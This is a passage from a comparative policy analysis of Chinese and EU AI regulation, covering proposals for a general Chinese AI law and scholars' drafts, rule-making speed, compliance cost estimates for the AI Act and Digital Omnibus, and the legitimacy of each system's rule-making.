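Critics also find a gap in the rules on copyright. The lawyer Zeng Lin told Procuratorate Daily that China's Copyright Law has no clause on training AI. The generative AI measures forbid infringement, but they are only a departmental rule. A court can cite them to explain what care a developer should have taken, but it cannot base a finding of infringement directly on them. The present rules are therefore not enough, but this does not show that China needs a general AI law, since Zeng's own remedy is to amend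 the Copyright Law and issue judicial interpretations and guiding cases, which is close to what Wang Hongyu proposed.

Chinese AI companies argued that early duties would burden an industry that was behind its American rivals and short of advanced chips, so development should come first. Regulators have listened to them before, softening or removing many of the duties in the first draft of the generative AI measures.

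Yu Fei, a vice-president of China University of Political Science and Law, argued at a Beijing conference that scattered rules, inconsistent standards and unclear liability are themselves a burden on companies, according to the Beijing News report *法治保障如何护航人工智能发展？* (2026). Yu is right about the companion start-up, which has to work out which of four rules apply to it. But a general law would save the start-up that work only if it merged or repealed some of the existing duties. Otherwise, the start-up would have to read five texts instead of four.

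Zhi also raises the common objection that a single law covering every industry tends to stay vague. This objection would hold even if the technology stopped changing. It is a reason not to put every duty in one law, but it matters less for questions that arise in every industry, such as who pays when several companies' systems together cause a loss.

### The case for a general law

Supporters of a general law argue that the present rules rank too low. In 2025 several deputies to the National People's Congress, including Quan Heng of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, called for a national statute, arguing that the data laws each regulate a single element of AI and that local regulations carry too little authority for systems used across regions. Even Zhi agrees that the rules on filing, transparency and security assessment should be raised to a higher rank, to make them more authoritative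 and easier to enforce, but would wait until the time is right. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) lists this change among the priorities for the next three to five years.

The second complaint is that each ministry regulates its own field. According to MLex, the regulators involved include those for internet, industry, technology, security and science, and their agendas often differ. Their rules can overlap or leave gaps.

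AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for a user, make the gaps easier to see. Suppose an agent orders the wrong meal or pays twice. One company may have supplied the model, a second the agent and a third the payment interface, and the restaurant has accepted the order in good faith. Rules written for one kind of service do not easily settle whether the order binds the user or who must cover the loss. A court could apply the Civil Code's rules on authority and mistake, but no statute yet adapts them to this chain of companies.

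The debate also covers extreme risks. A department that wanted to inspect a model still in the laboratory, or pause its development, would have to look for a legal basis in the broad wording of the amended Cybersecurity Law, because the generative AI measures do not cover this. The current Five-Year Plan calls for safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but it is a policy document, not a law. AI Safety in China points out that the plan's only concrete examples of risk are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, has called for an emergency mechanism across departments, with regular drills.

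These are good arguments for a statute, but a statute to address extreme risks need not be general. The legislature could pass a narrow law on the most capable models and leave chatbots and hiring tools to the ministries.

### The scholars' drafts

There is no official draft of a general AI law, so legal scholars have written their own. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in August 2023 and has revised it since. A group that included Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun published another draft in March 2024. The two drafts differ most on licensing and the regulator.

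| Question | Academy's model law | 2024 scholars' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licence? | Anyone who develops or provides AI on a "negative list" | Only those who need one under another law or administrative regulation |
| How does the draft sort AI? | Activities on the list and all others, with extra duties for foundation models | "Critical AI" and the rest, graded by importance and possible harm |
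| Who supervises? | A dedicated National AI Office | Existing departments, with a national coordination mechanism |

A negative list names the activities that need a government permit, and any activity not on the list can go ahead without one. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a collection of expert comments on the first version, Jason Zhou of the consultancy Concordia AI observed that the drafters had not specified how officials would compile the list. How strict the model law would be therefore depends on a list that does not exist. The model law is more specific about foundation models, which are large models that can serve many purposes. A body made up mainly of outsiders would have to report every year on the social responsibility of these models' developers. The 2025 version, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, keeps the licensing system.

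Under the 2024 draft, which AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) reproduces in English, "critical AI" covers three main groups:

- AI in critical information infrastructure
- AI with a significant effect on people's life, freedom or dignity
- foundation models above a certain level of computing power, size or use

Officials would decide which systems qualify. A provider would then have seven working days to register, and developers and providers would have to assess the risks at least once a year, themselves or through an outside organisation. Officials could also carry out random inspections and tests. The draft also leaves the most important number, the level for foundation models, to be set later.

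The Nanjing University proposal of April 2026, a "basic law", runs to 13 pages, against about 30 for each of the older drafts, and leaves the details to later rules. It still has risk categories. Prohibited uses include terrorism, manipulation of minors and large-scale unlawful surveillance. The high-risk list covers fields that the EU also regulates, such as education, employment and the courts, but adds a Chinese concern about systems capable of mass dissemination or "social mobilization". According to AI Safety in China, the lead author, Chen Kun, had earlier proposed three companion statutes, on risk regulation, innovation and the public sector. Licensing would presumably belong in the statute on risk regulation.

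The Zhejiang University draft of October 2026 leans towards lighter procedures rather than more licensing. Scholars told Caixin that it responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance, too many steps before launch and the burden on small firms. A second version followed on 7 November and covers AI agents at length. It assesses risk by what an agent does. If a payment or deletion could cause serious or nearly irreversible harm, a person must confirm it or set firm limits beforehand.

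The second version also covers the mistaken meal order. It separates whether the order binds the user from who pays for the loss, and makes each company responsible for the part of the process it actually controls (Yang Feng, 2026, *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*). The company that deals with the user has to accept the complaint even if it blames a supplier. These provisions could help a customer a good deal, but they mostly concern contract and compensation law and contribute little to the dispute over a lead regulator.

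Any of these drafts may influence the official one, or none may. In 2005, scholars wrote a draft privacy law at a government office's request, but the project then stalled for years. DigiChina notes that little of their text appears in the privacy law that took effect in 2021.

### Would a framework law be comprehensive?

Like the AI Act, a short framework law on the Nanjing pattern would apply to AI in every sector and leave much of the detail for others to write. The two would differ in how much a company must do before that detail exists.

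Once the AI Act's postponed duties apply, a European vendor of hiring software will break the law if it has not checked its training data for bias, even if the relevant standard is not ready. Under a Chinese law of general principles, the same vendor would know that its product was high-risk but might have to wait for a ministry to specify the required tests and records. The Nanjing draft goes somewhat beyond principles by setting separate obligations for developers, providers, deployers and users, and by giving rights to the people affected. A rejected job applicant might be able to rely on those rights directly. Still, AI Safety in China describes the draft as much less comprehensive than the AI Act.

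A framework law would therefore not make China's system comprehensive in the EU's sense. But it would give ministries a firmer legal basis for imposing duties on companies that do not serve the public, while letting the ministries change the details themselves. According to Geopolitechs, a Chinese copy of the AI Act would be a genuine surprise, but a law could take a form between that and the present patchwork. The planning commission's plan for one foundational law and several targeted ones would be such a form.

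## Speed of rule-making and cost of compliance

The case for "small, flexible, and fast" legislation in China rests on the assumption that targeted rules save regulators time and companies money. Tan (2026), in *China's AI Regulation Shift*, agrees that targeted rules are faster, since a comprehensive law might have taken years, but expects small start-ups to struggle with the demands of several ministries. Published dates settle most of the question of speed, but there is less evidence on cost, especially for China.

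### Four measures of speed

A regulator can notice a new technology early but take years to write a rule for it, or write the rule quickly but not correct its mistakes. The table therefore lists four intervals separately, in whole months.

| Interval | China: generative AI measures | China: companion rule | EU: general-purpose models | EU: high-risk systems, listed uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New technology to first draft | 4 | 32 or more | 6 | No clear starting point |
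| First draft to adopted rule | 3 | 3 | 12 | 38 |
| Adoption to application | 1 | 3 | 14 | 42 (originally 26) |
| Known defect to correction | 6 | No correction yet | No correction yet | 15 |

For generative AI and general-purpose models, the count starts with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The CAC published its draft on 11 April 2023. That June, the European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act, which included duties for developers of large models. The Council had adopted a text covering "general purpose AI systems" only six days after ChatGPT came out, so some EU legislators had already anticipated the issue. The general-purpose rules took 12 months to become law counted from the Parliament's version, or 18 counted from the Council's.

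Companion apps have no such obvious starting date. The Chinese developer MiniMax removed its companion app Glow from several app stores in April 2023 because of pornographic content, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). In June 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator summoned another app, Zhumengdao, over content that harmed minors. The draft companion rule followed six months later, at least 32 months after the first public sign of trouble, so China wrote this rule quickly but started late.

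The figures also compare different kinds of law, since the Chinese rules are departmental rules and the AI Act is a statute. China has been slow with statutes too. Its general AI law still has no official draft more than three years after the State Council first planned one. The EU can move fast when it changes only part of a law. The Digital Omnibus took eight months from proposal to entry into force. According to the Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, the Parliament opened negotiations with the Council on 26 March 2026, the same day it agreed its position. To go that fast, the Commission skipped a separate impact assessment, arguing that its amendments were technical, but the European Parliament's research service noted that not everyone agreed.

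A long interval between adoption and application delays a rule but also gives companies time to prepare. Chinese chatbot providers had five weeks between the final text and the day it took effect, while developers of general-purpose models in Europe had almost 14 months.

The last row of the table measures how long each system took to address the same defect, a legal duty with no document explaining how to show compliance. In China, the period runs from August 2023, when the generative AI measures took effect, to February 2024, when TC260 published its tests. In the EU, it runs from April 2025, when the standards bodies missed their first deadline, to July 2026, when the Omnibus took effect. China was faster, and TC260 supplied the missing tests, whereas the Omnibus only gave the standards bodies more time. But during the gap the duty already applied to Chinese providers and not to European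 vendors.

### How the generative AI rule became softer

The CAC changed its generative AI rule considerably in the three months between the draft and the final text. MLex judged that the draft's obligations could have overburdened companies.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Work that never reaches the public | No explicit exemption | Exempt |
| Accuracy of output | Output must be true and accurate | Provider takes effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
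| Quality of training data | Provider guarantees that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider takes effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every service to the public | Only services with "public opinion" properties |
| Unlawful output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a recurrence | Act promptly and correct the model, with no fixed deadline |

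The changes on accuracy and training data mattered most. The draft required all output to be true, which no provider could honestly have promised, because language models produce plausible text that is sometimes false. The final text instead requires providers to take "effective" measures against false answers. Providers can obey this rule, but it is vaguer, because a company can tell whether an answer is false more easily than whether its measures are effective.

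Some of the vagueness may be due to the speed of drafting. The CAC had three months for comments and redrafting, and it did not define "the public" or set a pass mark for the security assessment. TC260 set the pass marks in 2024 and revised them in the 2025 national standard, so a company that had built its tests around the earlier document had to check them again. The companion rule also changed considerably in three months. The draft required a team to take over conversations in a crisis, but a start-up that spent the winter of 2026 setting one up learned in April that it could use other measures.

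European companies had this kind of trouble too, although the EU drafted its rules more slowly. The AI Act took 38 months of legislative work but left words such as "appropriate" for later standards to define, and the EU postponed the main deadline for high-risk systems six days before it arrived. A vendor that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than the law turned out to require, though the work may have improved its product.

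### The European Commission's cost estimates

Compliance cost has five parts: preparing documents and procedures, testing, waiting before launch, changing the product, and uncertainty about what the regulator will accept. Estimates for the AI Act mainly cover preparation, testing and some product changes, because economists can count the hours these take.

Most of the compliance cost figures in circulation for the EU AI Act come from one study for the European Commission, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021). Renda and colleagues took a hypothetical AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, listed the tasks that each planned requirement would create, and estimated what those tasks would cost, partly using standard time estimates from the German statistical office.

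| Requirement | Estimated cost per system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is an annual cost, equal to 17% of the development cost. Only €10,977 of it is the labour of existing staff, and the rest pays for outside data and services and for new employees. Renda and colleagues then allowed for work that companies would do anyway, such as checking that a product is accurate, which lowered the 2025 figure to €18,629, or 11%.

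Several assumptions probably make these estimates too low. Renda and colleagues used a wage of €32 an hour, which most of the experts at an October 2020 workshop thought was too low for AI specialists. Doubling the wage would raise the total from €29,277 to about €40,000 if nothing else changed. They also left out the cost of outside lawyers and consultants, which a small firm without its own legal department may rely on heavily. Because the Act did not yet exist, they estimated the cost of five requirements from a 2020 policy paper instead.

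They estimated two other costs separately. An outside examination of one system would cost €16,800 to €23,000. A new quality management system, which the Act now requires, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Setting one up could cost more than developing the AI product, although a company with several products would pay for the setup only once. The final Act also lets providers adapt the quality management system to their size.

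The Commission's impact assessment used lower numbers. The Parliament's research service puts the assessment's maximum at €10,000, close to the study's figure for existing staff alone.

The study's total is still quoted as if it were new. *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) summarises an American opinion article that quotes a technology magazine's estimate of about €29,300 per system per year. This is almost certainly the 2021 figure, rounded. The same article attributes to the Commission an April 2026 estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra costs for certain high-risk systems already covered by product safety and quality rules. If that is right, the Commission now expects much higher costs than it did in 2021, even for companies with quality procedures in place.

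### The dispute over the estimates

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, calculated from the same material that the law would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years. Renda and colleagues had estimated the cost at €347 million to €726 million for the EU in 2025.

Two assumptions account for most of the gap. Renda and colleagues assumed that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. Without that limit, their upper figure for 2025 rises from €726 million to €7.3 billion. If companies would also do none of the required work without the Act, it rises to about €11.4 billion, close to the center's number. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), by CEPS, the think tank that had led the study, called the €31 billion figure a gross exaggeration for these reasons. It also objected that the center had treated whole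 sectors, such as education and health, as high-risk, although the Act lists only particular uses within them.

Ben Mueller, who wrote the center's paper, had already said the figure accounted for quality management systems. Commission staff said they had left these systems out because most companies making AI already had one, and that including them would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). It is doubtful that a two-year-old company selling hiring software already has such a system, though a maker of medical devices may.

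CEPS makes the stronger case about the total cost, because most AI systems have no high-risk duties. The critics have a stronger point about small firms, but they exaggerated it too. The center's figure of €400,000 for a small business appears to add the highest set-up cost to a year's maintenance. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, argued that a new quality system would cut the profits of an average small or medium-sized firm by 40%, assuming a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%, which also implies a cost of €400,000. But most of this is a one-off expense, and maintenance of €71,400 in each later year would take about 7% of the same firm's profit. A start-up with no profit is worse off than the firm in Voss's example, because it has to find the money before it has customers.

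Newer industry figures are higher. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an industry contribution to The Parliament Magazine, cites the German AI Association's 2025 estimate of €300,000 a year in operating costs, with more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. The association represents companies that would have to pay these costs, and most providers of high-risk systems with listed uses won't need outside certification.

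None of these estimates covers effects on the wider market. A UK government evidence paper pointed out that Renda and colleagues counted only compliance costs, and so left out effects such as higher prices for customers, market uncertainty, and any gain in consumer trust. A gain in trust could lower the net cost.

### The savings claimed for the Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated that its proposed changes to the AI Act would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million a year. It gave the calculation for each item:

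| Proposed change | Calculation | Annual saving |
|---|---|---|
| No AI literacy duty for companies | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Later start for high-risk duties | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
| Central supervision by the AI Office | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 | €3.7 million |
| Simpler documents for small mid-caps | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
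| No registration of exempt systems | 1,485 companies × €100 | €0.15 million |

More than half of even the higher total comes from AI literacy, meaning staff's understanding of the AI they use. The €1,000 per company is a rough guess, as the Commission more or less admitted. It had never assessed the cost of this duty, because the Parliament and the Council added it to the Act later. The estimate also counts the duty's full cost as saved, but the final law only weakened the duty, so companies will save less than the table shows. They will also save less on registration, which the final law shortened instead of abolishing.

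The estimated saving from the delay is based on a survey in which the Commission asked companies how much more they would pay to comply without harmonised standards. A fifth expected an increase of more than 80%, 13% expected 50% to 80%, and 27% expected 20% to 50%. The remaining 40% could not say. The Commission's average of 34% can be reached only by counting those 40% as expecting no increase. Among the companies that gave an answer, the average would be about 57%. This is also the best available estimate of the cost of uncertainty in Europe, though it measures expected rather than actual costs.

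Press reports sometimes attributed the savings to the wrong measure. Eunews (2025) attributed savings of at least €225 million a year to simpler rules for small and mid-sized firms. That figure matches the combined savings from the AI literacy and small mid-cap measures, but the small mid-cap measure accounts for only €2.5 million of it. The European Commission (2025) claimed larger savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 for the whole digital package, which includes data and cybersecurity rules.

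The proposal to stop registering systems that providers had declared exempt offered the smallest saving, at €100 per company, but drew some of the strongest opposition. Consumer groups, doctors and data protection authorities all wanted to keep the registration, which was a cheap way for outsiders to see how often providers used the exemption.

### The evidence on costs in China

Cost figures for China are hard to find, so any per-service estimate to compare with the €29,277 would be guesswork. Tan writes that companies spend money cleaning their training data by hand to suit official ideology, but gives no amount. The evidence on time, workload and lost products is better.

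Under the standard for generative AI, people must check at least 4,000 items of training data and the answers to at least 1,000 questions. If each check takes two minutes, that is about 167 hours, or roughly four weeks' work for one person. A provider that fails a test must repeat part of this work. Providers also need time to write and update the test questions and to monitor the service. The standard does not specify how many monitors they need, so the continuing cost of monitoring could be anything from one part-time salary to the payroll of a large department.

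For a company filing in China, waiting probably costs more than testing. Filing takes about two to six months, and a start-up has to pay salaries and rent in the meantime. Ten employees at the €32 an hour that Renda and colleagues used would cost about €51,000 a month. Chinese wages differ, and the employees would have other work, but a few months' delay could still easily cost a small company more than preparing its documents. In the EU, a provider that assesses its own system doesn't have to wait for official approval. Providers that need an outside assessor may have to wait for one, because suitable assessors are in "extremely short supply", according to Renda and colleagues.

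The companion rule is the clearest example of the losses that changing a product can cause. Tencent removed companion characters from its assistant Yuanbao on 30 June 2026. In early July, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would switch off custom agents in Doubao and Qwen, two of China's biggest consumer AI apps. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reports that Qwen's users would lose their agents' settings and chat histories, and that users protested losing the histories. Doubao's users had until 15 October to move their data to a sister app, Maoxiang.

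The companies seem to have removed more than the rule required. People had used these features to build tutors and assistants as well as romantic characters, and the rule exempts tools for work and education (Xinhua, *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots*, 2026). Doubao gave only "product function adjustments" as its reason. *China rolls out new AI governance, data protection measures* (Li, 2026) reports that some major platforms suspended the features pending further review. A company that cannot easily tell a tutor with a personality from a companion may find it safest to switch off both. If that happened here, uncertainty caused part of the loss, and clearer boundaries could have prevented it.

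### Is China's approach cheap?

Compliance probably costs a large platform little relative to its income. ByteDance can spread the cost of lawyers, testers and content reviewers over a huge number of users, and it already moderates content for its other services. It could also keep companionship in one specialised app and remove it from its general assistant. But it gives up freedom over its products, which no estimate of paperwork would capture. Sixth Tone reports that several rival chatbots saw an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen, and began to ask for identity checks.

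A start-up's compliance burden depends on what it sells. A company that trains its own chatbot in China has to file, pass the tests and wait. In the EU, the same company mainly has to meet the transparency duties if its model is too small to count as general-purpose. Compliance in China costs even more for a companion app because of its extra safety duties, though building on a model that another company has filed makes compliance easier.

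Hiring software, by contrast, costs more to bring into compliance in the EU than in China. A vendor in China has almost no AI-specific costs, though data protection law still applies. From December 2027, an EU vendor without a quality management system could pay about €290,000 to €430,000 in its first year, if the 2021 estimates are right and it gets no benefit from the simpler procedures for small firms. This total includes the set-up cost, a year's maintenance and the cost per system, but not legal advice. The EU vendor has to check for bias before the software rejects any applicants. The Chinese vendor's costs are lower partly because applicants bear that risk instead.

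Businesses that only use AI have the strongest reason to consider China's rules cheap to comply with. The generative AI measures and the companion rule don't apply to their internal tools. According to Li, companies that handle the personal information of fewer than 100,000 people have also had simpler data protection duties since 1 September 2026. An EU business that uses AI for low-risk tasks also has few duties, but one that uses it to rank applicants will need trained supervisors, logs and notices.

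Li reports that Chinese financial regulators are drafting guidelines that would require banks to get their risk committee's approval for high-risk uses of AI and to file their use of outside models with the Cyberspace Administration of China. If more sectors follow, a business that uses AI but doesn't develop it will have to keep track of several sets of rules.

### Regulation and investment

Critics of the AI Act often say that it drives investment away from Europe. ITIF (2021) warned that the Act would deter investment in European start-ups and push founders abroad, but described these costs as unquantifiable. *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations* recounts that executives at 163 companies signed a letter in 2023 calling the planned law "bureaucratic", and that 110 companies asked for a postponement in 2025. These letters are evidence of what companies believed, or wanted legislators to believe,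 but not of how much money went elsewhere.

The AI Act is unlikely to have had a large direct effect so far, because the high-risk duties, which account for most of the estimated cost, have not yet begun. Europe's worries about falling behind also predate the Act. But investors can react to a law before it applies, and years of changing dates may have deterred some of them.

The estimated costs also look too small to explain a large gap. If 10% of systems are high-risk and compliance adds 11% to the cost of developing each one, the average cost of AI development rises by about 1%. Even if the true cost were three times as high, investors would have stronger reasons than compliance costs to prefer one continent to another. But the burden is uneven. A general chatbot company would hardly notice a 1% increase, while a young firm selling software for schools or recruiters might lose its funding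 because of compliance costs.

There are other explanations for Europe's position. In a 2024 report, the former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta blamed the EU's division into 27 national markets, which keeps companies from growing as they can in America or China. Data protection law may also matter more than the AI Act. Mario Draghi, who wrote a report on European competitiveness for the Commission, has said that the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, raised European companies' data costs by 20% relative to American ones, according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* Draghi also called for suspending the AI Act's high-risk rules.

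China's experience does not show that light regulation attracts investment either, because its chatbots need official approval before launch and the number of filed services still grew by two-thirds in the first ten months of 2026. Public money helps Chinese developers. According to MLex, government venture funds often invest in AI companies first and private funds follow, while cities such as Shenzhen offer subsidies. But American restrictions on advanced chips hold these developers back whatever the CAC decides. An investor comparing China with Europe is therefore comparing markets, subsidies and access to chips as well as rules.

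Scholars disagree about the Act's effect on innovation. The Parliament's research service cites Luca Holst and colleagues, who found that some transparency requirements may affect innovation, and Karin Väyrynen and colleagues, who argue that the Act sets "guardrails, not barriers" and could increase public trust. Once the high-risk duties apply, researchers could test the effect better by comparing funding for European start-ups that score people's creditworthiness, which is a high-risk use, with funding for those that detect financial fraud, which is not. Both sell similar technology to the same banks, so a gap that opened between them would be hard to attribute to chips, subsidies or fragmented markets.

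## Legitimacy of the two ways of making rules

A company may obey an AI rule because it fears a penalty or because it thinks the rule should be obeyed. Regulators need the second motive wherever they cannot check compliance, and both China and the EU leave companies to test many of their own systems. In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (2003) defines legitimacy by its effect on obedience. People who believe a government is legitimate feel bound to follow a policy that goes against their interests, even when they could easily avoid punishment.

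On this view, a rule needs more legitimacy the more it interferes with things people care about. A rule on what a chatbot may say about history needs much more legitimacy than a rule on the height of a label. So does a decision to leave job applicants without protection for another sixteen months.

### Three grounds for accepting a rule

Scharpf names two grounds on which people might accept a rule. A rule has "input" legitimacy if the people it affects have a say in it, above all by electing those who make it. It has "output" legitimacy if it solves a problem those people share. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Vivien Schmidt added "throughput" legitimacy for the process in between, which depends on whether rule-makers work competently and openly, answer for their decisions, and listen to all the interests concerned.

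A law on hiring software could succeed or fail on each ground separately. Job applicants participate if they vote for the legislators who pass it. The procedure is fair if groups that speak for applicants can read the draft and get the same hearing as software companies. The result is good if the law leads employers to reject fewer people for bad reasons.

Strength on one ground of legitimacy does not always make up for weakness on another. According to Schmidt, good results may compensate for weak participation, and strong participation for poor results, but a careful procedure is unlikely to persuade the public to accept a bad policy. A corrupt or biased procedure, however, damages confidence in both participation and results. Scharpf takes a stricter view, arguing that in national democracies no ground can fully replace another.

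China has accepted both procedure and results as standards, at least on paper. It promises openness and public participation in law-making in its Legislation Law, and its government claims to deliver good results. The two scholars' test therefore seems fair to apply to China, although both had democracies in mind and Scharpf notes that governments have also claimed obedience on religious, traditional and ideological grounds.

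### How China drafts an AI rule

Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, reconstructed how the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis came about, partly from conversations with people who had advised on them. The usual steps are these:

1. A bureau of the CAC, the internet regulator, writes a draft with outside lawyers and engineers. More than a hundred experts may advise on one rule, and some of them write parts of it.
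2. The bureau sends the draft to the rest of the CAC and then to other ministries.
3. The CAC publishes the draft for comment. It accepted comments on the generative AI draft from 11 April to 10 May 2023.
4. The ministries comment on a revised version before the CAC issues the final rule, often jointly with some of them.

Any company or citizen can comment at the third step. The rest of the process is hard to follow from outside. The CAC does not always reveal who its advisers are, and the final text does not name the bureau that wrote it. Sheehan had to infer which bureau it was from the office that received the comments.

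People outside government can still change a rule, as food delivery drivers did indirectly. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how drivers ran red lights to meet delivery times set by an algorithm. The article caused a public outcry, and the 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms requires platforms to protect such workers' pay and rest. Advisers told Sheehan that the article had prompted this provision. But the state would not let drivers organise and bargain for themselves. Police had often detained the leaders of their strikes, and they arrested a prominent labour organiser in early 2021.

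The public also cannot force a change. China has no competitive national elections, and its officials answer to the superiors who evaluate them. The Administrative Litigation Law does not let anyone sue to annul a departmental rule. Judges would be in a weak position even if it did. Angela Huyue Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* explains that they work under the Communist Party's close oversight and have to follow central policy. A start-up that considers the companion rule unlawful therefore has to persuade the government to change it.

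### How much influence Chinese companies have

Companies have more ways to persuade the government than most people do. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, argue that private firms help to shape China's AI rules, and that the common picture of policy as commands from the top leaves them out. Together with Sheehan and Zhang, they describe at least four channels for this influence.

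| Channel | Example | Effect on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | In 2020 Tencent's research institute proposed "deep synthesis" as a neutral term for what officials called deepfakes | The CAC used the term in its rule |
| Seats in national political bodies | Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called for laws to support self-driving cars | Hard to separate from other influences |
| Standards committees | SenseTime, iFlytek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei have helped write national AI standards | Probably considerable, but the firms' individual contributions are unclear |
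| Lobbying on drafts | Technology firms opposed data protection clauses in the E-Commerce Law | Legislators removed most of the eight clauses |

Companies that influence rules do not always get what they want. Tencent's report discussed many harmless uses of synthetic media, and Sheehan thinks this may have encouraged the CAC to write a broader rule than one on deepfakes alone. Li may welcome the draft road traffic law because it would make self-driving cars legal, but it would also make manufacturers responsible for traffic violations.

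Companies also cultivate local officials. Cheng and Lim cite research on 6,541 annual records of Chinese firms from 2007 to 2018, which found that the firms spent more on entertainment and donations when local leaders changed. No public register shows what the firms asked for in return.

Cheng and Lim conclude that Chinese AI governance is collaborative and "not necessarily autocratic". Their evidence supports the first part better than the second. Consulting Huawei makes the process less top-down, but it gives no more voice to delivery drivers or rejected job applicants. Companies also depend on the state's goodwill. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, gives the example of the AI company Manus, whose executives could not leave the country while the government investigated the company's sale to Meta, which it later blocked.

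### Do China's rules protect the public?

Zhang argues that China's generative AI measures and several local AI laws offer the public little protection. Zhang sees their main use as informing companies about government policy and coordinating the many bodies involved in developing AI. Zhang takes this idea from the legal scholar Richard McAdams, who calls such effects the "expressive powers" of law, as opposed to its power to punish.

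Investment law provides an example of such a signal. Chinese internet firms had long used a complicated ownership structure to get around limits on foreign investment. A 2015 draft law would have tightened control of these structures, but the final 2019 law did not mention them. Many investors took the omission as a sign that the government would tolerate the structures. Zhang thinks companies could read the generative AI measures the same way, because the CAC had dropped or softened so many duties from its first draft.

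The measures also repeat much existing law without making it clearer. For instance, they forbid providers to infringe intellectual property when training a model, but do not explain what counts as infringement. Three of the departments that co-issued the measures exist partly to promote technology or industry, and Zhang believes they pushed for less strict rules. The government also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys from them, so it has its own reasons to regulate them lightly.

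Zhang's argument fits the generative AI measures well, especially since they exempt AI that companies use internally. It needs some correction, though, because users lost little real protection when the CAC dropped its impossible demand that all output be true. A signal can also protect people. When the CAC made clear in 2026 that it would not tolerate virtual partners for minors, platforms withdrew more features than the companion rule required. That rule, which did not exist when Zhang wrote, is hard to describe as mainly a message of support for industry.

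Sheehan judges the rules more favourably, writing that they give Chinese citizens meaningful protection from companies, but not from the party-state. China's registry, for example, lists algorithms that companies use, and the state sees much more of the information than the public does. New York City's directory of algorithms, which one expert mentioned to the CAC during drafting, lists algorithms that city agencies use, so that residents can monitor their government.

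### Elections, amendments and courts in the EU

People in the EU have a more direct say in AI rules than people in China do. They elect the European Parliament, and the ministers in the Council come from national governments that answer to their own parliaments.

Both bodies changed the text of the Digital Omnibus. They rejected some of the Commission's simplifications, as the University of Turku recounts, and added the ban on AI-generated intimate images. The proposal, the Parliament's amendments and the final law are all public, so anyone can check that the ban did not come from the Commission. Readers can also compare the draft and final texts of China's generative AI measures, but they cannot see which ministry asked for a change or who voted against it.

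The EU process is not fully open either, because the Parliament and the Council settle their differences in private meetings known as trilogues. Participation is also weaker than in a national democracy. Scharpf argues that majority rule needs a political community whose members accept it, and that Europeans do not yet form one. Schmidt adds that the EU splits the three grounds of legitimacy between levels, since most political participation takes place within the member states while the EU supplies much of the procedure and the results. A voter who dislikes the AI Act can vote against a party that supported it, but has no EU government to vote out.

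The EU courts can annul a regulation that breaches the treaties or fundamental rights. Companies and citizens can ask them directly to do so only under narrow conditions, but they can argue in a national court that an EU law is invalid. If the national court agrees, it must refer the question to the Court of Justice. Scharpf worries about the power this gives judges, because their interpretation of the treaties can be reversed only by a treaty change that every member state ratifies. This worry applies less to their interpretation of the AI Act, because the Parliament and the Council can amend its wording.

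### Lobbying and standards bodies in Europe

European companies lobby openly and sometimes get what they ask for. In 2025, companies asked in a letter for the AI Act to be postponed. A year later the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties, though the delay in finishing the standards may have mattered more than the letter. Consumer organisations and doctors also had some success, as the register of exempt systems they had defended was kept.

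Schmidt treats the balance between business and groups such as trade unions as a test of fair procedure. In an earlier working paper of the same title, Schmidt (2010) conceded that it is not always clear whether lobbying counts as political participation or as part of the procedure. For example, a consumer group participates in politics when it presses members of Parliament, but its work is part of the procedure when it sits on an advisory committee.

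Representation is probably most unbalanced in the bodies that write technical standards. According to the University of Turku, critics complain that the European process is opaque and that rich technology companies could capture it. Both problems can arise without bad faith. A large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for the 41 months that the first standard for the AI Act took, but an organisation of job-seekers probably cannot. EU law requires the standards bodies to encourage consumers, workers and small firms to participate, but national standards organisations cast the votes.

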